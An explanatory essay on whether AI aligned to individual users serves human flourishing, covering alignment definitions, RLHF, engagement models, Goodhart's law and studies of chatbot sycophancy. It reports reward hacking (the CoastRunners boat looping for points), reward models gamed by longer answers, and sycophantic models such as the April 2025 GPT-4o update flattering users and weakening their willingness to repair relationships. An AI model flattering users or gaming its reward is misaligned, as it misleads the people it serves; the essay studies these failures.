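# Whether aligning AI to individual users is enough for human flourishing, and what positive visions of AI add

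## What does it mean to align an AI to an individual user?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Most of it concerns a single AI and the person or organisation it serves. Researchers ask how to get the AI to do what its user means, even when the task is long or the AI knows more than the user does. Fewer have asked whether people's lives and societies would go well if every assistant faithfully did what its user wanted.

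In January 2025, Joel Lehman, a machine learning researcher formerly at Uber AI and OpenAI, discussed this question with Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, a podcast about research on the risks of AI. Lehman said capitalism is great, but its downside is that "we get what we want, but not what we need". Lehman worries that AI may become extremely good at supplying what people want, which could harm their ability to make sense of the world, their dealings with one another and political stability.

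Filan objected that people also want to understand the world and have meaningful relationships. An AI that does what people want should therefore supply these too, which would close the gap between wants and needs. Lehman agreed that people have a sense of what a meaningful life would look like, but thought they had gradually given up parts of it for convenience over the past decade or two. Lehman compared this to "reward hacking", in which an AI finds a way to score well on its objective without doing what the objective was for, and suggested that one part of society is now doing this to another. Lehman's example was the companion chatbot Replika. If the market rewards companions that say whatever makes the user feel good, developers may build them, and these companions may do nothing to connect the user with other people.

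Lehman offered this as a rough intuition and admitted that what will happen is hard to know. Filan's objection still partly holds, since both accept that people want good things. They disagree about which of a person's wants an AI would end up serving.

### Whose goals, and which of them

Economists call the party who hands over a task the principal. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, carry the word over to AI, where the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI acts. Individual alignment is then an AI's reliably doing what its own principal intends or prefers. (Korinek and Balwit call this direct alignment, and contrast it with social alignment, which takes in everyone the system affects.)

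A well-known and still narrower definition comes from Paul Christiano (2018), whose *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition covers the AI's motive, not its competence. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to buy what they wanted. The definition also excludes the problem of working out what the right thing to do is, which Christiano thought was less urgent and likely to need other techniques. Christiano acknowledges that nobody has made clear what "what H wants" means.

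*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by Iason Gabriel of DeepMind, distinguishes six things an AI could align with. It mainly considers the case of one person and one AI. The field had tended to focus on a single human operator, as *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) observed. The six can call for different responses even to a trivial request, such as a player telling an assistant at one in the morning, "Help me stay up and finish this game."

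An assistant that follows *instructions* keeps the player awake. It might sound an alarm every five minutes through the closing scene and recommend an unsafe amount of coffee. Gabriel illustrates this risk with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. A real case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an AI that had learned to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

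An assistant that follows *expressed intentions* understands that the player wants to see the game's ending tonight, so it gives hints for the last level and suggests an easier setting. This is most of what people would call good service. But a clear intention can still rest on a mistake, for example if the player has forgotten about an exam tomorrow.

*Revealed preferences* are the preferences an observer infers from a person's choices alone. The player has stayed up past 2 a.m. on nine of the last ten nights, so the assistant concludes that they prefer play to sleep and downloads the next game before they finish this one. This approach is attractive because the AI can observe behaviour and need not keep asking people what they want. But many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour. Someone who loves the game, someone who dreads the morning and someone who cannot stop might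 all stay up equally late. People also choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they give too little weight to the future, and people who have had few opportunities learn to want less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an "emerging consensus" that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment.

So perhaps the assistant should act on *informed preferences*, meaning what the player would want if they were rational and knew the facts. It would mention that the last chapter takes four hours and that the exam is at nine, which would prevent many bad nights. But the assistant would then be correcting the preferences it infers from the player's behaviour, and somebody has to decide what counts as a correction. Gabriel adds David Hume's point that someone can have all the facts and reason soundly about means while pursuing any goal, even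 a self-destructive one, so a player who knows everything about sleep may still keep playing.

The last two targets use a standard that doesn't depend on what the player wants. With *interests*, the assistant does what is objectively best for the player, which probably means suggesting that they save the game and go to bed. If they are finishing it with old friends after a miserable month, though, staying up may be better. Gabriel thinks people disagree less than one might expect about the core of human interests, which includes health, education, autonomy and social relationships. But an act can benefit a person and still be morally wrong, as theft can be. With *values*, therefore, the assistant does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that. If the player has promised to drive a neighbour to hospital at six, the assistant would take that promise into account.

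Gabriel favours aligning AI to values, because moral principles can leave a user free to direct the AI within limits. This leaves open which principles to use and who should choose them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) also argues that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. Gabriel still takes the same general approach in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025), written with Keeling and colleagues, which argues that AI agents should align with users' wellbeing and with social norms as well as with what users and developers intend.

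Aligning an AI to an individual user can mean having it follow anything from the user's instructions to their informed preferences. In each case, the standard is what the user wants, perhaps slightly corrected. An AI that instead serves interests or values has a standard by which the user can want the wrong thing.

### Learning from comparisons

Unlike philosophers, who can leave "what the user wants" open, developers need a way to measure it. For language models, they have largely used people's comparisons of answers, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic description. A team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 on example answers that the contractors wrote for some 13,000 prompts. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors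 then ranked several of the model's answers, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the team adjusted the language model by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The arithmetic in the middle step is simple. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, the reward model gives each answer a single score. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, then

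P(a judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A has an even chance of winning when the scores are equal, and about a 73 per cent chance when its score is one point higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

The score therefore depends on which of two answers someone preferred on reading them, not on how things turned out afterwards. In the original work, the judges didn't have to live with the advice either. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that the judges answer narrow questions, such as how well a reply follows an instruction, rather than judging what is good for the user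 as a whole. A developer can tell judges to mark down flattery or dangerous advice, so the method need not reward whatever pleases, but this only works for problems the judges can detect.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a mock shop to measure how much this matters. They trained one version of a small language model on judgments made at the end of a sales conversation, and another on judgments made after the judge had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. The judge in training was also a language model, standing in for a customer. Then 200 people shopped with one of the two versions. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. They rated the chatbot, learned whether they had bought the right thing, and rated it again.

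| Training signal | Rating at once (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgment | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Judgment in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

In the first column, customers who rated on the spot could barely tell the two chatbots apart, though one of them was leading people to buy the wrong television. Real judges might have trained the models differently, and it is easy to mislead people in a shop where only the chatbot can see the specifications. Still, the mechanism is plausible well beyond shops, and some harms, such as those from a year of late nights, take longer to show than the few minutes it took here.

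The customers wanted an 8K television and did not get one. This was a failure of individual alignment, which the hindsight method partly repaired. It shows that approval in the moment is a poor guide to what people want. Whether getting what they want is good for them is a separate question, and the answer depends on what "good for them" means.

### What a good life is

Flourishing is a life going well over the long run, and it includes health, relationships, meaning, autonomy and growth. "Wellbeing" is a convenient name for the parts researchers can measure, although philosophers often use it for the whole. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for AI that actively supports flourishing, sorts theories of what makes a life good into four families.

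- **Pleasure.** A life goes well to the extent that it contains happiness and satisfaction and is free of suffering.
- **Desire satisfaction.** A life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The desired thing has to happen in fact; a convincing illusion of it does not count.
- **Objective goods.** Some things, such as friendship, knowledge and autonomy, are good for a person whether or not they enjoy or want them.
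- **Excellence of character.** A life goes well when a person develops and exercises human capacities such as courage, compassion and practical wisdom.

On the simplest desire theory of well-being, people are better off to the extent that their present desires come true, so an individually aligned AI that always delivers what its user wants makes that user better off by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry traces the popularity of desire theories to welfare economics. Pleasure is hard to measure, but economists can infer people's preferences from their choices, then rank and price them. Machine learning researchers adopted this approach, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes philosophers who consider desire theory the dominant account of well-being of the past century. Desire theory also avoids a problem with objective-list theories,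 which can count something as good for people even if it leaves them "utterly cold".

The simplest desire theory, on which satisfying any desire improves a person's life, is hard to believe. Derek Parfit imagined a free, unlimited drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for more of it every morning. A lifetime of doses would satisfy thousands of desires, but few people would say it made the life better. Desire theorists can give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, or count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. But each answer weakens the guarantee that giving users what they want improves their lives. An AI could satisfy a user's desire to play a game tonight and, in doing so, frustrate their desire to become a doctor. Individual alignment then secures a good life only if the AI serves the desires that the theory counts, and an AI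 that learns from clicks or quick ratings has little way to identify them.

On the other three theories, an AI that does what people want is not guaranteed to help them flourish. It will bring them pleasure, friendship or wisdom to the extent that they want those things and act on that desire. People often do, as Filan pointed out, but how often is an empirical question. Intentions still matter. Laukkonen and colleagues treat alignment with intentions as a necessary building block, because developers who cannot get an AI to do what someone means are unlikely to get it to support something as complicated as that person's flourishing.

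### Two gaps

Even if every assistant served its own user without error, things could still go wrong in two unrelated ways.

A person's choices may not be good for them. Suppose someone asks an AI to help them play games every night, and it does. A year later, they are tired, behind at work and out of touch with friends. This can happen without any malfunction or anyone else's involvement.

Assistants that each help their own user succeed may also leave the users worse off as a group. If the game ranks its players every week, each assistant correctly works out that one more hour tonight would raise its user's rank, and helps them play it. When everyone plays the extra hour, the rankings end up much the same and everyone loses an hour of sleep. The players may be choosing sensibly, given what the others are doing. Telling them more about the value of sleep would not change much, because anyone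 who stops alone drops in the rankings. They need an agreement that everyone stops at midnight, and an assistant that serves only one player cannot make one by itself.

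## Why might getting what we choose not make our lives better?

An assistant that grants every request for one more game can harm its user only if people's choices are sometimes a poor guide to what is good for them. Much of economics and machine learning assumes that choices are a reliable guide.

### Reading wants from choices

Revealed preferences are the preferences an observer infers from a person's choices alone. If they are consistent enough, economists can summarize them in a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The person then acts as if trying to get the highest number available.

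People's choices suit machine learning well because a learning algorithm needs a quantity to maximise and plenty of data, and choices supply both and are easy to record. Online services therefore track engagement, such as clicks, viewing time and return visits. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) defines engagement as behaviour "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or others, which leaves open whether it does. Chatbots are also trained on people's preferences, a practice that *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces back to revealed preference theory.

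Real people are not perfectly consistent, so researchers usually add some noise. In the most common version, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, the probability of a choice grows with its expected utility:

P(choice) ∝ e^(β × expected utility)

β measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. When β is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they come to almost always take the option they prefer most. With two options and β set to 1, the formula is the same one that turns a reward model's scores into the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another.

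The player stayed up on nine of the last ten nights. With β at 1, the model implies that staying up has a utility about 2.2 points higher than going to bed, since e^2.2 is about 9, and that the one early night was the mistake.

The theory rules out addiction in the same way. If people by definition prefer whatever they choose, they can never choose against their preferences, and a smoker who has tried to quit eight times simply prefers smoking. In *Machine Love*, a proposal for AI that supports people's growth, Lehman (2023) points out that this makes irrational behaviour "axiomatically impossible". Lehman quotes the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, who remark drily that anyone setting drug policy should ideally know whether 18-year-olds who start a lifelong addiction have correctly worked out that it will maximise their wellbeing. Adding random errors to the theory doesn't help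 much, because they would push the smoker towards quitting as often as away from it, while temptation consistently pushes towards smoking.

More data about people's behaviour would not reveal what they want either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues their preferences and one who systematically acts against them, and that favouring the simpler explanation does not determine which is correct. An observer must therefore already assume something about how people go wrong to infer what they want from what they do.

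### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The guest may have loved them, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. A host who goes by behaviour alone will refill the bowl, and may leave the guest worse off.

In their model, a user goes through a stream of items, such as videos, one at a time. An impulsive part of the user reacts to each item at once, and a reflective part thinks ahead. Four quantities matter:

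- v is the average value of an item to the reflective part;
- W is what the same time would be worth away from the screen;
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective part still wants more;
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive part, so that the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. At first the user is getting something out of it. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. Then the reflective part has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook them. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these wastes time worth W. So

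session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose an item is worth 1.5, the time it takes is worth 1 elsewhere, and q is 0.9. The service then makes its content steadily more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
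| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Between the first row and the third, sessions get 30 per cent longer and the user loses 60 per cent of the value. By the last row the user has stopped opening the app, because the reflective part makes that decision and now expects a visit to do more harm than good. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". The company's engagement figures keep improving until the user quits.

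The company could also have reached 13 items honestly. If p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.92 because more of the content holds the user's interest, the average session is again 13 items long but worth 6.5 to the user instead of 2. Session length alone does not show which case occurred.

Moreishness is not always bad, since good stories are also hard to put down. Suppose that the value of an item rises with p, from 1.5 when p is 0 towards 2.5 as p approaches 1. The user does best when p is about 0.68, with sessions of 12 items worth 9.7 in total. A company that maximises engagement will raise p to about 0.93, where sessions last 24 items and are worth nothing in total. Engagement can be a poor measure of value even when the user has perfect self-control. For example, someone who wants to mend a tap will spend longer on a series of rambling videos than on one good one.

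The company in this model aims only to make users happy, and it fails because it can see only what they do. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a browser plug-in that reordered the feed on the user's behalf would have the same problem. So would an AI assistant that served only its user but learned the user's wishes by watching their behavior, so the model is relevant to aligning AI to individual users as well as to advertising businesses.

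Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of a person's reflective part as the person's "actual" ones, but somebody who regrets every idle hour may be too hard on themselves. There is better evidence that people have conflicting preferences. One study of customers of Quickflix, a DVD rental service, found that they did not always watch films in the order they had queued them.

### Maslow's Gridworld

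Users in the Kleinberg model can always choose not to use the service, so on average it never leaves them worse off than if it didn't exist. Lehman built a simulation in which users don't have that option.

Lehman starts with super-stimuli, products such as cheesecake, pornography and social media that arouse a desire more strongly than anything did in the environment where the desire evolved. Other animals respond to super-stimuli too. Some male beetles, for example, mistake beer bottles for females. A wish for company normally leads people to other people, but a product that triggers the same attraction can draw them in without providing any company.

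Maslow's Gridworld is an eight-by-eight board on which a simulated agent moves around. The agent has five needs, which the psychologist Abraham Maslow ranked in this order: bodily needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation (fulfilling one's potential). Each need has a level from 0 to 100, which falls by 1 at each step.

Some squares, or cells, serve a need. Each of these has a salience, which is how strongly it attracts the agent, and a replenishment rate, which is how well it satisfies the need. Each step the agent spends on a cell raises that need by 7 points multiplied by the replenishment rate. The agent always attends to its lowest unmet need. It explores until it finds a cell that serves this need, and from then on it goes to the most salient one it has found. It stays there until the need is full or a lower need has dropped to zero.

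Lehman compared two fixed environments. In the supportive one, a cell's replenishment rate is proportional to its salience, so the cells that attract the agent most also replenish it fastest. The adversarial one has extra belonging cells that attract the agent strongly but do little to satisfy it. These represent things like a social media feed, which can soothe a lonely person without making them less lonely.

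At the normal rate of 1, an agent on a belonging cell gains 7 points and loses 1 at each step, so it fills an empty need in about 17 steps. At a rate of 0.25, it gains 1.75 points and loses 1, so filling the need takes about 133 steps. But its bodily needs and safety run out within 100 steps, even if they were full when it arrived, so it has to leave to restore them. It then returns to the same cell, which is still the most salient one it knows, and rarely gets as far as esteem.

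Lehman measured flourishing as the average number of needs met at each step. Over 40 runs, flourishing was lower in the adversarial environment and fell further as the added cells became less satisfying. Engagement, the time the agent spent on cells instead of wandering, was higher. If the added cells made no difference, chance would produce gaps this large less than once in 100,000 tries (p < 1e-5).

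In the second experiment, the bad cells arose from an evolutionary search instead of being designed. Lehman began with the supportive environment and let the search redesign it, while the agent's behaviour stayed the same. The search kept 30 versions of the environment at a time. In each round it dropped the worse half and bred replacements from the rest, with small random changes. It could vary the number of cells of each kind, and the salience and replenishment rate of some of the belonging cells.

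When the search selected for flourishing, engagement rose too, because an agent that easily finds what it needs wanders less. When it selected for engagement, both rose at first, but then flourishing fell while engagement kept rising. The search had filled the board with belonging cells that were hard to resist but barely satisfying. It had kept few cells for self-actualisation but plenty for the lower needs, so the agent could top those up quickly and return to the belonging cells. On average, the agent met 2.38 of its five needs, compared with about 3.5 when the search selected for flourishing.

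These results aren't evidence about people. The agent follows salience because Lehman programmed it to. It never learns that a cell is disappointing and can't leave the board, whereas real people do learn, and some delete the app. Given the simulation's rules, the results had to come out roughly as they did, and the tiny p-values show only that they weren't a fluke of the random layouts.

A toy model can show that an argument is internally consistent. In this one, a harmful environment grew out of a good one without anyone intending harm, because the search rewarded the wrong thing. The order of events also matters, since a company that checked on its users early in the engagement run would have found them better off than before.

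### Goodhart's law

Both models illustrate Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people start to optimise it. The length of a visit is some indication of how much the visitor enjoyed it, as long as nobody is working to make visits longer.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this can happen. The simplest is that the measure was only roughly right to begin with. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get tall players who play somewhat worse than expected. Sometimes the measure works well over the usual range but fails at extremes, which is hard to foresee because it works until then. The engagement run in the gridworld failed this way.

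The measure and the goal may also rise together only because something else drives both. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and the language model then produces longer answers that are no better. Lastly, a clever enough AI may manipulate the measure deliberately.

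*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a measure leaves out some of what people care about. In its example, a feed has four qualities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The feed's total value is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. The designers optimise only the first two qualities because they are easier to measure.

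Suppose the feed starts with scores of 1 for each of the two qualities its designers measure and 7 for each of the two they don't, for a total of 16. As the software shifts attention to the measured qualities, the total climbs to 20, with all four scores at 5. It then falls to about 14, with 7.1 for each measured quality and nothing for the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general result. If the unmeasured things can get bad enough, and gains elsewhere cannot make up for them, then optimising any fixed and incomplete measure will eventually leave people worse off than they started. They also show that people can avoid this by revising the measure at regular intervals, as when a user notices the late nights and complains.

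An AI that learns from our choices can mistake means for ends, because much of what people choose is only a means to something else. Someone opens a dating app, for example, to find a partner and stop using dating apps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even slightly confusing the two can lead to very bad results. In its main example, reaching the real goal gives the AI a large reward, but the AI must then wait a very long time before it can earn anything more. If the designers have attached even a small reward to the means, the AI never moves on to the goal, because it can collect that small reward indefinitely by staying where it is.

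Goodhart's law is a tendency, though, and some measures remain useful when they are optimised. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the effect across a wide range of environments in which AIs learn by trial and error. But *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that the outcome depends on the error in the measure, meaning the difference between the goal and the measure. In the worst case, the goal's expected value falls to its minimum as the measure keeps rising. In the best case, the measure stays informative and the goal's expected value rises to its maximum. Similarly, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly as good for users as maximising their welfare, provided that no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

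### Could a better reading of preferences close the gap?

Filan's objection to Lehman, that people also want understanding and real relationships, applies to these models too. In the Kleinberg model, the reflective part of the user knows what it wants, but the company is looking at the wrong evidence and might do better with more evidence.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to get it. The simplest is to ask people how long they meant to stay. In the third row of the table, the user wanted 10 items and watched 13, and the difference shows how moreish the content is. A company can also look at how many people visit, since long visits by a shrinking number of people are a bad sign. Or it can suggest a break, after which users who were merely hooked will often leave, while those who are enjoying themselves will carry on.

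*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) combines what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. It gives each item two scores for each user: enrichment, which is its real value to that person, and temptation, which is its pull. Both affect choices and ratings, but the paper assumes that enrichment counts for more in ratings, because people stop to think before they rate. For example, a viewer might give enrichment a weight of 30 per cent when choosing and 70 per cent when rating, with temptation making up the rest. If a documentary has 9 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, and a reality show has 3 and 8, the viewer will choose the show, by 6.5 to 4.1, but would rate the documentary higher, by 6.9 to 4.5. Given the weights and each item's choice and rating scores, software can calculate its enrichment.

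A service that recommends only worthy films will lose its viewers to something worse. One of the three once ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. Anwar and colleagues therefore recommend what will enrich people most, taking into account whether they will actually watch it and what else they could be doing. A student who should be revising, for example, may be best off with no recommendation at all. In simulations and on real film ratings, this method beat both a system based on users' choices and one based only on enrichment.

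Besbes and Kanoria (2024) reach an even more hopeful conclusion in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*. In their model, optimising engagement can greatly reduce the value users get. But a patient company that mixes popular items with riskier ones, which a few users might love, can come close to maximising both engagement and value to users.

At least part of the gap comes from misreading preferences, and developers can narrow it. How far they can narrow it depends on how reliable the second source of evidence is. Ratings have problems too, as the mock shop showed. People also say they want things that they never want when the time comes, like the unwatched DVD.

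Still, people's choices, though flawed, are often better evidence of what is good for them than an outsider's theory. Lehman uses Maslow's hierarchy as a simple example of a richer model of people, without claiming that it is literally true. An assistant that took it literally would keep a struggling painter out of the studio until the rent was secure. But the painter knows things about painting, and about their own life, that no theory of needs contains. People do sometimes choose badly, as when guests overeat crisps, but that does not justify restricting their good options.

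We can accept this and still distrust some choices more than others. In Lehman's supportive environment, the agent chose what it needed. It stopped doing so when the environment contained options whose attraction far exceeded their benefit. Choices are therefore weaker evidence of what benefits people when somebody has designed the options to be chosen. They are stronger evidence when people have thought longer, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AIs give such choices more weight. An AI assistant has difficulty relying on its user's choices because it often writes the options itself and may change what the user prefers over time.

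### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even an AI that perfectly identified its user's preferences would have the wrong goal.

They argue, in part, that a preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reason. Two people may both prefer a quiet flat, one because she sleeps badly and the other because he records music at home. An assistant that has only the ranking can't tell which of them would accept a noisy street in exchange for thicker walls. In their account, people judge the options by various values, such as health, beauty or honesty, then weigh these judgments against one another, as far as they can, before deciding. Preferences result from this process, so an assistant has to account for the values and judgments behind them to get new cases right.

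Sometimes people cannot weigh their options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. A utility function must give each option a number, so it cannot represent this person's preferences accurately.

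Preferences also change. If someone changes their mind because they have learned something, an assistant can aim for what they would want once informed. But people's preferences can also change because they gradually drift, because they set out to become different, or because they get used to having little. In these cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, and we can't tell from the preferences themselves which ones the assistant should serve.

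A defender of preferences could reply that values are just more inputs, and that a good enough utility function would include them all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in this but think it falls short, because using such a function still means assuming that people can always trade one value off against another, and it leaves out why they made the trades they did. They still accept that matching preferences is fine for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know roughly how to balance cost against quality.

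For an assistant that helps with all parts of a person's life, they propose aiming for the ideal of a good assistant instead. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what its user wants. When a choice is truly hard, it helps the user see the options clearly and doesn't pretend that one is best. It puts the user's values ahead of passing requests, leaves room for those values to develop, and refuses to harm other people. The user's preferences are still useful evidence of how to help them.

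The proposal revises individual alignment rather than abandoning it, since the assistant still works for one user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that developers already do something similar when they ask judges whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful. The judges are applying standards for an assistant, not reporting what they want for themselves. But the proposal needs a new source for these standards, because users' preferences no longer supply them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that everyone with a stake should negotiate them.

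*Position* (2026), an argument for aligning AI with people's aspirations, agrees that matching preferences is a mistake but rejects negotiation as the remedy, because a negotiation among people with bad values may simply approve those values. It also identifies a different main problem: even coherent, locally legitimate preferences often make societies work badly. It proposes holding AI to a fixed, objective minimum instead, and accepts that this rules out a great many of the preferences people have.

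## What do studies of chatbot users show about approval and wellbeing?

To learn whether people prefer AI assistants that serve them worse, researchers have to measure which version people like and how those people are doing some time later. They also have to assign the versions at random, because people who talk to chatbots a lot differ from those who don't. Several teams have run trials like this since 2025, but the best-known evidence comes from a product launch that went wrong.

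### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. This version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

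OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's automated tests also looked good, though none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users and launched it. After seeing how it behaved after launch, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused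 too much on short-term feedback.

The version that OpenAI withdrew after four days had done well on the usual measures of approval. But OpenAI published no figures from these tests and didn't measure how the version affected users' lives. It had also changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. An optimist could add that the mistake lasted less than a week. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend continually revising an incomplete measure, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

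### Flattering advice

On one Reddit forum, people describe a dispute and ask readers whether they behaved badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave AI models 2,000 of these posts from people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

The team then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read an AI reply that either took their side or faulted them. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers had told the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much the average ratings from people who got the sycophantic AI differed from the other participants' ratings.

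| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's response | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

People gave better ratings to the AI that left them less inclined to apologise or make amends. It is less clear whether this AI served them worse. The researchers had told the other AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from the scolding. In the second experiment they also looked for ambiguous disputes, and nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Participants reported their intentions straight after the chat, so we don't know who went on to apologise.

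Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, using a neutral AI that laid out several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. After a single conversation with the sycophantic AI rather than the neutral one, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand their situation, and felt less need to talk about it further.

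In its main trial, the team divided 1,364 Americans into four groups. Three groups had twelve conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and the fourth had none. The conversations covered topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers chose because uncritical agreement could be harmful. Throughout the three weeks, people with the sycophantic AI found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it than people with the neutral one. But they ended up less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

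That is a difference of 0.20 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people vary). The sycophantic group spent as much time with others as the neutral group and felt no less understood by them. But they felt only 0.13 points more understood by people than by the AI, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group. The trial found no difference in general mood between the AI groups, and the researchers had registered social satisfaction in advance only as an exploratory measure.

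Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people try all three AIs, unlabelled, for three turns each, then choose the one they most wanted to continue with. A majority (54.6 per cent) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

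Together, these two results are the most direct evidence that people prefer an assistant that serves them worse. But the harm is small, and nearly half of the participants chose one of the less flattering AIs.

### Ratings of real conversations

Trials have to assign topics to participants, so it helps to know how often things go wrong in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models read and classify the conversations.

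Researchers looked for three kinds of risk: that a user would come to believe something false, leave a moral judgment to the AI, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. In one pattern, users asked Claude what to write to a partner or relative, sent the message and immediately regretted it, with some saying, "It wasn't me."

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. These figures measure potential harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that a user's reliance on a chatbot can resemble a patient's reliance on a doctor, which may be justified. Claude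 also misread some of the conversations.

The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was above average for conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds, and for those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. But it was well below average for conversations in which users had acted on the AI's words or judgment against their own values, and often said they regretted it.

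Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore seem to reflect only the harms that users notice. Users can easily miss a harm such as a false belief, because it is hard to notice that one of your own beliefs is false. However, these ratings cannot show that users preferred the risky answers, since users were not offered a different answer to the same question. People may also give high ratings because they are grateful for help with something personal.

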